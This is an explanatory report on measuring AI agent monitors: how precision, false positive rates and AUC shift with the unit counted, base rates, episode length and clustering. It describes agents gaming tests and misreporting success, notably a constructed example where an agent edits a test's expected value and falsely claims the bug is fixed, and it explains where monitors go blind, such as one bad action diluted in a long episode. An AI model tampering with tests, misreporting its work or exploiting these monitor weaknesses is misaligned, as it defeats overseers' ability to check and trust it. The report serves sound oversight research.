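# Units of analysis and base rates in scoring AI misbehavior monitors

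## What a monitor's accuracy figures count

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an assignment by running commands, calling tools, editing files and sending messages on a computer. An AI monitor is a second model, or a set of rules, that reads what the agent does and gives it a suspicion score or a flag. Organisations that run many agents use monitors because agents sometimes cheat, leak data or misreport their work, and nobody has time to read every log. Researchers describe a monitor's quality using the true positive rate, the false positive rate, precision and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), all of which were used in medicine and computer security long before. These figures are calculated from counts, so the same monitor can get a good figure or a poor one depending on what the tester counted, which examples went into the test and how rare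 misconduct was among them.

### A run with one doctored test

In a constructed example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program that miscounts the days in leap years. The agent takes 40 actions. It reads the code, attempts a repair and runs the program's tests, which compare the program's output with expected values. One test still fails. At action 21, the agent opens the test file and changes the expected value from 366 to 365 so that the faulty program passes. It spends the next 18 actions tidying the code and writing documentation, and at action 40 it tells the company that the bug is gone.

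Each of the 40 steps is an action. The full sequence of steps is an episode, which other authors call a trajectory, transcript or run. The assignment is the task, and an agent may attempt one task in many episodes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, makes the same distinctions but calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of a trial a transcript. The unit of analysis is whichever of these the tester counts once when tallying hits and false alarms.

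Agents do tamper with tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions and told the agents to prioritise the instructions, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set built from real software projects. Some models wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. These results come from 2025 models on tasks that no agent could pass honestly, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

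### Where the label "bad" goes

In the leap-year run, action 21 is clearly bad. One labeller might also mark action 40 as bad because it is a false report, while another might treat it as part of the same offence. The other 38 actions are ordinary work. The episode as a whole is bad. The task is harder to label. If the agent attempts it ten times and doctors the test once, a tester can call the task bad because misconduct occurred at least once, or record one bad attempt in ten.

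*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels both whole episodes and single steps, for agents doing jobs such as banking and travel booking with no attacker involved. Its 430 risky episodes contain 978 risky steps, a little over two each. Episodes in the collection average 24 steps, so roughly nine in ten steps of a risky episode are harmless (own calculation, which assumes that risky and safe episodes are about equally long). That share partly reflects how the collection was built, since most of the episodes are synthetic and the builders planted between one and three faults in each risky one. Finding the bad step was much harder than judging the whole episode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 on whole-episode verdicts, but about 46 when it had to locate the bad step to within three steps and name the broad kind of failure.

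An action's label also depends on the assignment. *ImpossibleBench* forbade changes to the tests, but plenty of honest work requires them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 stages of work because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen for tampering found no tests disabled with skip markers and no cases where the agent's version of the tests passed while the originals failed. A rule that flagged every edited test would have flagged 88% of those stages (own calculation).

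An episode can also be bad even when every action in it passes inspection. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarize it, and email the summary outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use the term "safety drift" for a run in which each action is safe given its immediate context but the sequence breaks a safety rule. They had a language model judge each action with no memory of the earlier ones. On a small test of 72 runs, it flagged 52.6% of the violating runs and 38.2% of the safe ones. Their labels call for some caution because rules assigned most of them from the tool and the sensitivity of the file, without checking what the email contained, so a properly cleaned summary could have been labeled a leak.

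Some labelling rules derive an episode's label from its steps. In *OS-Sentinel* (2025), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, an episode is unsafe if at least one step is, and annotators mark the first such step. Under that rule, the episode with the emailed summary counts as safe unless an annotator marks one of its steps as unsafe, presumably the sending. Judging only the whole episode avoids this problem, but *PASTABench* (2026) points out that the verdict then comes after the last action, too late for anyone to step in.

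Labelling runs by outcome gives yet another result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted one fault in each of 300 runs of a simulated customer-support desk. Of these runs, 175 still ended in the correct refund or the correct referral to a human. One such fault is refunding the right amount without the eligibility check that the desk's procedure requires. A tester who checked only the outcome would label all 175 as good.

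Where an episode starts and ends is also a choice. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over half-finished work from a weaker model that had already gamed the tests or falsified a record. The strongest models' pass rate dropped from 97% to 81%. If the successor leaves a doctored test in place and reports success, its episode contains tampering only if the log starts before the weaker model altered the test.

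### Four counts and the figures built on them

Once the tester has chosen a unit of analysis and labelled every example, all the usual accuracy figures for a flagging monitor can be calculated from four counts. The table below shows these counts, using invented numbers, for a monitor run on 200 episodes, with each episode counted as one unit.

| | Bad episodes | Good episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
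| Monitor raises a flag | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Monitor raises no flag | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad units that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Medical authors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning authors call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good units that the monitor flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Medical authors usually report its complement, specificity. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged units that are bad, here 16 of 25, or 64%. The base rate is the share of units that are bad in the population where people use the monitor. In a test set, the tester can choose that share freely, and here it is 10%.

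The true positive rate uses only the bad episodes, and the false positive rate uses only the good ones. Adding a thousand good episodes of the same kind would change neither rate. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are bad, so it uses both groups and changes with their relative sizes.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the two single-column rates under other names. Its miss rate is the share of bad samples that the monitor lets through, or one minus the true positive rate (20% in the table), and its false alarm rate is the false positive rate. The paper tests 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 bad responses or runs, each paired with a harmless one to the same request, for 3,010 samples in all. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Half the samples are bad by construction, so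 precision measured on this set would be a poor guide to precision in use.

Many monitors score each episode and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose three bad episodes score 9, 7 and 4, and four good ones score 8, 5, 3 and 2. With the threshold at 6, the monitor catches two of the three bad episodes and flags one good one. At 4, it catches all three and flags two good ones. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a miss would be and how many alerts reviewers can examine.

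AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (*Radiology*, 1982) showed that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a monitor, this is the share of all pairs of one bad and one good unit in which the bad unit scores higher. The seven episodes make 12 such pairs, and the bad episode scores higher in 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A review, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, gives an equivalent interpretation of AUC as the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates.

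Copying each good episode in the original seven a hundred times leaves the AUC at 0.75, although at a threshold of 6 the monitor now raises 100 false alarms for its two hits. Replacing the original seven's good episode that scored 8 with an easier one that scores 1 raises the AUC to 0.92 without any change to the monitor, because the bad episodes now score higher in 11 of the 12 pairs (own calculations).

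### Precision when bad cases are rare

If b is the base rate, then

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

The numerator is the share of all units that are both bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are good and flagged. For the table of 200 episodes this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), which is 64% again. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, explained the formula to doctors in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and applied it to a liver scan. In the original study of the scan, three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers and the scan's precision was 0.88. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had abnormal livers, the same scan's precision would be 0.45.

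With rarer conditions the drop is far steeper. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works through a medical test before turning to alarms on computer networks. The test is 99% accurate in both directions: it is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. The formula gives

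(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

so a person with a positive result has about a 1% chance of being ill. Whole people make this easier to believe. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% test positive, which is 9,999. The 99 sick people are sitting in a crowd of 10,098 positives. Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too.

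The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents. One of Mohammadi's monitors read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Three quarters of the test runs were faulty, so about 85% of its flags were right (own calculation). Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be right. A better monitor checked every step and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.6%. At a base rate of 5%, anywhere from 55% to 100% of that monitor's flags could therefore be right.

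### Three choices behind the formula

Filling in the formula requires choosing which unit to count, which examples to measure the two rates on, and which base rate to assume.

All the inputs have to refer to the same unit. If each of the 20 bad episodes in the table contained two bad actions, and every episode had 40 actions, then 10% of the episodes would be bad but only 0.5% of the actions (own calculation). Combining a false positive rate per action with a base rate per episode therefore gives a meaningless result. Using flags on actions to classify episodes requires another rule, the simplest being that an episode is flagged if any of its actions is.

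The formula also treats the two rates as fixed traits of the monitor, but they hold only for cases like those in the test. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems and 42% to 65% of it in larger, multi-file software projects. Yang and colleagues trained a small model as a monitor on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. The same monitor missed 86% of cases on coding tasks where the misbehaviour was exploiting loopholes in the assignment or its scoring.

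The base rate is often the least certain input, because measuring it requires knowing how much misconduct no monitor caught. It also varies by task. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs, by their own labels, the agent broke a safety rule in all 100 research and communication runs and in 2 of 67 code-debugging runs. If Yang and colleagues' trained monitor kept its near-perfect detection and 3% false alarm rate in every setting, its precision would be 97% where half the cases are bad, 25% where one in a hundred is, and 3% where one in a thousand is (own calculation).

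## One monitor counted by action, by episode and by task

Suppose a company logs 10,000 episodes of 50 actions each, or 500,000 actions in total. Twenty episodes are bad, and each contains two bad actions. The company's monitor checks one action at a time and flags 80% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, and all figures derived from them are this report's own calculations.

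### Three precisions from one set of flags

The monitor flags 32 of the 40 bad actions and about 500 of the 499,960 good ones. Of its 532 flags, 32 are right, so its precision by action is 6.0%.

Reviewers mostly want to know which episodes to look into. Under the any-flag rule, one flagged action is enough to flag an episode, so a good episode goes unflagged only if the monitor passes all 50 of its actions. If the monitor's errors on different actions are independent, the chance of that is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%. The other 4.9% of good episodes, 487 of 9,980, get at least one false flag. A bad episode goes unflagged if the monitor misses both bad actions, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Recall by episode is therefore 96%, or 19.2 of the 20 bad episodes on average, and precision is 19.2 / (19.2 + 487), or 3.8%.

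Suppose also that the 10,000 episodes are 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and that the bad episodes all come from four tasks, five in each. A good task contains 1,000 good actions, so the monitor has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of flagging none of them. It therefore flags 63% of good tasks, along with all four bad ones.

| | By action | By episode | By task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 500,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
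| Bad units | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Base rate | 0.008% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 96% | about 100% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| True flags | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| False flags | 500 | 487 | 314 |
| Precision | 6.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

Precision falls as the unit changes from action to episode to task, even though the base rate rises a hundredfold and recall improves, both of which should raise it. The false flags are so spread out that two rarely occur in the same episode, so the 500 flagged actions come from 487 episodes. The true flags are clustered, with 32 of them in 19 episodes and four tasks. If the 20 bad episodes had been in 20 different tasks, precision by task would have been about 6%.

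The near-perfect recall by task is very weak evidence that the monitor works, because a monitor that flagged good and bad actions alike at 0.1% would still flag 63% of the bad tasks. Mohammadi found a real example of this problem in the customer-service judge that received only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input for each faulty run as for the clean run Mohammadi had made it from. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. Subtracting the flag rate on those clean runs brings the judge's score on the four types to zero. In the company's case, the same subtraction leaves 80 points by action, 91 by episode and 37 by task.

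The unit also affects how much a reviewer has to read to check a flag. The 506 flagged episodes contain about 25,000 actions, while the 318 flagged tasks contain 318,000. A reviewer who read every flagged task in full would read nearly two thirds of all the actions the company logged.

### How small rates add up

Any repeated check accumulates false alarms in this way, including yearly breast-cancer screening. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms from drift detectors, programs that compare each day's data with a reference sample and raise an alarm if the data seem to have changed. In the runs used here, Singh drew the daily batches from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. Each detector ran for 30 simulated days, five times. With 200 records a day, a detector using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, averaged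 0.2 alarm days per run. That is one false alarm in 150 days, so one of the five simulated months contained a false alarm (own calculation). A detector using the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, averaged 1.6 alarm days per run. At that rate, about four in five months would contain a false alarm if the days were independent (own calculation).

Singh's most striking result is that the stability index, with only 50 records a day, raised a false alarm on all 30 days. This shows that the index is unsuited to small samples. It is weaker evidence than it looks that small error rates accumulate, because the index's daily error rate was not small. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for multiple tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables list the same counts with and without it.

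An error in the expected rate matters more when a monitor adds up counts over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares monitors that watch a stream of traffic for a change and are allowed false alarms on 30% of clean streams. One monitor counts the items on which a classifier has low confidence. These items made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of the clean live traffic, and that small difference made the monitor raise an alarm on all 90 clean streams.

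The rates don't have to be equal. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives the general form for a monitor that looks for leaks between customers by running a request twice and blocking the response if anything differs. If part j of the response varies harmlessly with probability qⱼ, and the parts vary independently, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ).

If even one part, such as the wording, nearly always varies, the rule blocks close to 100% of clean traffic. When Xu had language models apply the rule, they blocked 75.7%. Xu attributes the shortfall to models not taking "any difference at all" literally. Xu also works out when adding a check improves the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. If the existing checks catch a share P of the leaks, and a new one would catch a further share p and flag a share q of harmless responses, the average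 improves only if p(1 − q)/q is greater than P. With P at 90% and p at 5%, the new check has to leave about 95% of harmless responses unflagged to help (own calculation).

### When false flags bunch together

The 3.8% figure assumes independent errors, but a monitor's errors are seldom independent. Suppose the company's monitor often wrongly flags one build script, and in some episodes the agent runs that script repeatedly. The 500 false flags might then fall in only 50 episodes, ten in each. Precision by action would still be 6.0%, but precision by episode would rise to 19.2 / (19.2 + 50), or about 28%.

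The false positive rate by action hardly constrains the rate by episode. If the monitor flags 0.1% of good actions, the share of good episodes it flags can be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. It is 0.1% if the monitor flags every action in ten episodes and none elsewhere, and 5% if no episode gets more than one false flag. If false flags are independent across actions, the share is close to 5%. Misses can cluster too. If a monitor that misses one bad action in an episode always misses the other, recall by episode is 80%, because the second bad action gives it no extra chance of catching the episode.

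A tester who has the logs can count the flagged episodes without assuming anything. When the only published figure is a rate per action, the any-flag formula gives a rough upper estimate of false alarms.

### Crossed units

It is easy to put figures for different units into one formula. The company might report that its monitor catches 96% of bad episodes, has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and works where 0.2% of episodes are bad. All three statements are true. The precision formula then gives

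(0.96 × 0.002) / (0.96 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.998) ≈ 66%,

and the true figure is 3.8%. The false positive rate belongs to actions and the other two numbers belong to episodes. The 66% would be right only in the freak case above, where every false flag belongs to a solid block of 50.

Researchers in time-series anomaly detection, which looks for faults in streams of readings from servers, spacecraft or factories, made a version of this mistake for years. From 2018 their default scoring method was point adjustment (Lyu 2026, *Did We Actually Fix It?*). If a detector flags any reading inside a faulty stretch, point adjustment counts every reading in that stretch as a hit, but it still counts false alarms one reading at a time. In the archive of 250 series that Lyu uses, the median faulty stretch is 101 readings long. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random would hit such a stretch 99% of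 the time (own calculation), and would get credit for all 101 readings after flagging about five. On synthetic data, Lyu reproduced the finding that had discredited the method in 2022. Purely random scores reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.89 out of 1. If each bad episode in the company's log is treated as a faulty stretch, point adjustment gives 960 hits and 499 false alarms, so precision is again 66%.

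Some scorers deliberately mix units. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists a composite score that combines recall by event with precision by reading, to reward both finding a fault and locating it closely. This is a defensible way to rank detectors, but a reviewer can't use the score to work out what share of the alerts will be real.

AUCs are also compared across units of analysis. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that drift away from the assigned task while using ordinary tools. The best single-step measure it tests reached an AUC of 73%. Its own scores for role, goal and evidence, combined over a whole run, reached 97% to 99% on the same runs. The paper concludes that single steps lack the information needed to detect the drift. That may well be right, but the comparison changes both the measure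 and the unit of analysis, and changing the unit can shift an AUC a long way even when the information stays the same.

### The AUC of a highest score

A short derivation shows how far AUC can move when the unit changes from actions to episodes. Most monitors give scores, and under the any-flag rule an episode's score is the highest score among its actions. Suppose the scores of good actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, a tester can rescale any monitor's scores to make this true without changing the AUC, which depends only on their order. Suppose also that a bad action scores below x with probability xᵏ. If k is 1, bad actions score just like good ones, and as k grows their scores move towards 1. A good action scores below a given x with probability x, so the AUC by action is the average score of a bad action, which is k/(k + 1), or 0.99 for k = 99.

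The highest of k evenly spread scores also falls below x with probability xᵏ, since all k of them have to. A bad action therefore behaves like k lottery tickets where a good action is one ticket, and the episode with the highest ticket wins. An episode of n actions, one of them bad, has k + n − 1 tickets. A good episode of the same length has n. Every ticket is equally likely to be the highest, so if the scores are independent the bad episode wins with probability

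AUC = (k + n − 1) / (k + 2n − 1).

For k = 99 this is 0.99 when an episode is a single action, 0.92 for ten actions and 0.75 for 50. At 200 actions it is 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The monitor still scores each action as well as before, but a longer good episode has more chances to produce one high score.

More bad actions bring the AUC back up. With b bad actions, the bad episode has bk + n − b tickets, and the AUC depends only on b/n, the share of the episode's actions that are bad. Five bad actions in 50 give an AUC of 0.92, the same as one in ten. If all 50 are bad, the AUC is 0.99 again. This monitor would therefore look excellent on a test set of agents that misbehave throughout an episode and mediocre on agents that doctor one test in a long episode.

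The company's monitor flags 80% of bad actions at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to a k of about 1,609. Its AUC is 0.9994 by action, 0.985 by episode and 0.94 by task. Although its AUC by episode is high, 96% of the episodes it flags are false alarms.

### Length as a clue

The lottery also shows what happens when bad and good episodes differ in length. A useless monitor, with k = 1, gives every action one ticket. If bad episodes have n₁ actions and good ones n₀, its AUC is

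n₁ / (n₁ + n₀).

A monitor that assigns random scores gets 0.67 when bad episodes are twice as long as good ones, and 0.91 when they are ten times as long. In practice, bad and good episodes are likely to differ in length, and either kind can be longer. A bad episode is long if the agent games a test after many failed repairs, and short if it does so immediately.

Some testers make the opposite error. They score bad episodes only up to the moment of harm, because a later flag would come too late, but score good episodes to the end. In the leap-year run, the agent doctored the test at action 21 of 40. If scoring stopped at action 21 in every bad run and at action 40 in every good run, a useless monitor would score 21/61, or 0.34, well below chance, and a monitor with k = 99 would score 0.75. Cutting the good runs at action 21 as well would raise the second monitor's score to 0.85 (own calculations).

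A fair cut applies the same rule to both groups. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tests whether an agent's uncertainty predicts failure, does this by cutting all runs at the same percentage of their progress. It calculates the AUC at each cut, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. But a run that is twice as long still contributes twice as many actions at every cut, so cutting at the same action number would be safer when a run's score is the maximum over its actions.

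He and colleagues deliberately left the runs in their collection unequal in length, arguing that equalizing them would create an artificial clue. The danger is that good and bad runs may differ in length, which their table of lengths can't show because it is broken down by task source, not by label. Padding runs is a more direct check. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test for models that compare two agent runs, adds redundant repeated steps to a run and records how often the judge prefers the longer version. A similar test for a monitor could pad good episodes with harmless actions and see whether the flag rate rises.

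Longer items don't necessarily hurt a monitor that doesn't take a maximum over many scores. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates a detector that gives each item a probability of failure. The study split each of 50 benchmark files at its median length and found a median AUC difference of −0.001 between long and short items. Where the detector did worse on long items, they were mostly agent runs or multi-turn conversations that lacked the reference used to label them. In a privacy test, the gap almost vanished once the detector was told which facts were secret. However, *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for the timing of flags, reports that every detector it tested scored worse on longer runs.

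### Other ways to score an episode

Averaging the action scores removes the advantage of length, since a useless monitor then gives long and short runs about the same score. But one bad action in a long run barely changes the average. The table compares the two rules for the monitor with k = 99 and episodes of 50 actions (own calculations, using a normal approximation for the mean).

| Bad actions among 50 | AUC with the highest score | AUC with the mean score |
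|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The mean catches up only when about a fifth of the actions are bad.

Both weaknesses appeared in a system built for real use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at every token (a word or part of a word), to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their units are tokens and prompts where the company has actions and episodes, but the problem of combining scores is the same. They set the thresholds without using any long prompts, then tested the probes on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens and on attacks buried in similarly long text. A probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. Two that took maxima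 missed none, but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1% to 2% of ordinary short ones. Other probes that took maxima did much better, and one flagged under 2% of the harmless long prompts, so training and design affect the results as well as the rule for combining scores. The team selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and then uses the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts and missed 3.0% of the long attacks. A monitor of actions could do the same with short runs of actions, though this would dilute misconduct that takes only one action.

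*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trains classifiers to spot made-up statements in long answers. Taking the maximum over tokens gave a higher AUC than taking the mean in all six conditions. For one model, the gap grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but for the smallest model it stayed at about one point.

He and colleagues score a run by the 95th percentile of its step scores, because the maximum reacts to a single misjudged step and the mean can hide a brief peak. In a run of 50 actions, that percentile lies between the third- and fourth-highest scores (own calculation), so one or two bad actions would barely move it. The percentile therefore suits misconduct that takes up at least a handful of steps.

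Summing an episode's action scores gives persistent misbehavior a higher score, but the sum also depends far more on episode length than the maximum does. If scores were uninformative and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and bad episodes were just 10% longer than 50-action good ones, the sum would have an AUC of about 0.80 and the maximum 0.52 (own calculation). Counting flags is also a sum. If the company required two flags before it flagged an episode, and errors were independent, precision would rise from 3.8% to about 53% while recall fell from 96% to 66%. Clustered false flags would reverse the gain in precision. If 50 episodes each contained ten false flags, all 50 would pass the two-flag test, recall would fall by the same amount, and precision would drop from 28% to about 20%.

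The company could keep using the maximum score but set the threshold by episode. To flag only 1% of good 50-action episodes, it would have to flag about 0.02% of good actions, a fifth of the present rate. For the monitor with k of about 1,609, recall by episode would fall to 48% and precision would rise to about 9%. A threshold that rises with length would give long and short episodes the same false positive rate, but harmless tidying after misconduct would then lengthen the episode and make the misconduct harder to flag. In live use, nobody knows the final length in advance. Statisticians use sequential tests in this situation because they keep the total chance of a false alarm under a limit however often someone checks. *What Changed?* (2026) compares a sequential test with repeated ordinary tests on streams of data. The sequential test raised no false alarms and took 20% longer than the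 ordinary tests to detect a real change.

The remaining option is to have a model read the whole episode and give one verdict. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the monitor reads a complete run, with the agent's private reasoning removed, and returns a single suspicion score from 1 to 10. Errors don't accumulate across separate decisions, and the monitor can connect a file opened early on with an email sent much later. However, the score arrives only after the run ends, and a reviewer can't tell from the score alone which part of the run to check.

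*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) directly compared this kind of reading with the any-flag rule. Eight models looked for errors in 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions, once with the whole solution in view and once a step at a time. In the step-by-step version, a solution counted as flagged if any of its steps was flagged. The average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate was 0.637 when models saw the whole solution and 0.614 when they went step by step. The models also couldn't see later steps when going step by step, so the small drop isn't due to the any-flag rule alone.

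The spread between models was much larger. Under the any-flag rule, DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, and the much stronger Fable 5 flagged 3%. If each solution had ten steps and false positives were independent, per-step false positive rates of 16% and 0.3% would produce those figures (own calculation). When given whole solutions, the same two models flagged 92% and 4%. V4 Flash flagged most error-free solutions in both conditions, but a tester who saw only its step-by-step result might have blamed the high rate on false positives accumulating across steps.

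### How much evidence half a million actions hold

The company measured its false positive rate on 499,960 good actions, which sounds like more data than anyone could need. Actions from one episode share an agent, an assignment and often the same few files, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Survey statisticians express the loss as the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of units in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the units of one cluster are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than units from different clusters do, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the number of independent units that would carry as much information.

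If the 500 false flags are independent, the design effect is 1, and the 95% range for the false positive rate runs from 0.091% to 0.109%. If they fall in 50 episodes, ten in each, ρ is about 0.18 and the design effect is about 10. The half million actions then give about as much information as 50,000 independent ones, and the range widens to between 0.07% and 0.13%, which is still usable because there is so much data.

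Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the correction to tests of language models. Miller's formula multiplies the two deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same cluster, sums these products, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average. When a model gets questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are positive and the error bar grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. This gives a design effect of 9.3, so the test is equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions (own calculation). Medical data can be nested in the same way. *Assessment of Rib Fracture in Acute Trauma Using Automatic Rib Segmentation* reports accuracy per rib and per patient, counting a patient as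 positive if any rib is broken. It treats each patient as a cluster when calculating the uncertainty of the per-rib figures.

For precision or AUC, where a formula is awkward, testers can use the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recalculate the figure, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the figure varies. They have to draw whole clusters. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each of 79 questions, so they drew whole questions, with all their solutions, 2,000 times. Drawing single solutions would have treated three answers to one question as independent and made the ranges too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters for the same reason. The company should draw whole episodes, or whole tasks if attempts at the same task resemble each other, as they usually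 will.

Clustering makes the error bars least reliable for the class with few cases. The company's 80% recall by action is based on 40 bad actions from four tasks. The naive 95% range, which treats those actions as independent, is 68% to 92%. If the monitor either recognises the kind of cheating a task invites or misses it, the company has closer to four observations than 40. The bootstrap can't fix this, because about 2% of resamples of the 500 tasks would contain no bad task, and the rest would draw their bad tasks from the same four. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual clustered error bars also fail on small data sets, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent units.

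Lyu shows how misleading an AUC can be with so few independent cases. Each series in the archive contains a single faulty stretch, and the readings inside it amount to roughly one independent case, so the AUC of a detector with no skill varies widely around 0.5. On a quarter of the series, the best of 11 no-skill detectors came within 10% of the best real detector's AUC.

Running the same tasks more often adds little information. With ρ at 0.5, the company's 40 bad actions are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and further attempts at those four tasks could never raise that number above eight.

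## Axelsson's computer network: false alarms when intrusions are rare

An intrusion detection system is a program that reads records of activity on a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. After his medical example, Axelsson worked through a calculation for such a system and argued that false alarms limit its usefulness more than missed attacks do. The same calculation applies to monitoring AI agents, as does a problem about units that Axelsson only partly resolved.

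### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers log about a million audit records a day, each describing an operation such as a login. Attackers attempt one or two intrusions a day. Axelsson estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs, that an average intrusion affects ten records. Using two intrusions a day, that makes 20 affected records in a million, a base rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. One security officer handles the alarms alongside other duties.

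With these numbers the precision formula becomes

precision = (0.00002 × TPR) / (0.00002 × TPR + 0.99998 × FPR).

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% at the same false positive rate, 58% are real. If it catches every intrusion but has a false positive rate of 10⁻³, only about 2% are real.

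Axelsson explains the pattern by noting that the formula multiplies the false positive rate by almost 1 and the true positive rate by only 0.00002, so false alarms dominate. This is slightly misleading, because the odds that an alarm is real depend on the ratio of the two rates, and doubling the true positive rate helps exactly as much as halving the false positive rate. But the two rates differ in how much they can improve. A detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can improve the ratio by a factor of 1.4 at most by catching the rest, while cutting the false positive rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ improves it a hundredfold (own calculation).

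Missed intrusions also matter, but precision does not include them. Axelsson calculated how often the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong, but this rate is useless for comparing detectors because it is close to 100% for all of them. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998% (own calculation).

### Two alarms in three, or two in twelve

Axelsson gets his base rate by counting records. To estimate the officer's workload, he groups the records in tens, which gives 100,000 "events" a day. A false positive rate of 10⁻⁵ then means one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. Because he groups the harmless records as well as the bad ones, the base rate is still two in 100,000 and precision is still two thirds.

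Bundling records into alerts does change how good the detector has to be. At a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per record, a million records a day produce ten false alarms. These come from single records scattered through the day, so they stay separate even if the officer's software merges each intrusion's ten flagged records into one alert. With a detector that catches everything, the officer would see 12 alerts a day, of which two are real (own calculations).

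| What counts as one alert | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged record | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Each flagged event, at an FPR of 10⁻⁵ per event | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| One per intrusion, but one per harmless record | 2 | 10 | 17% |

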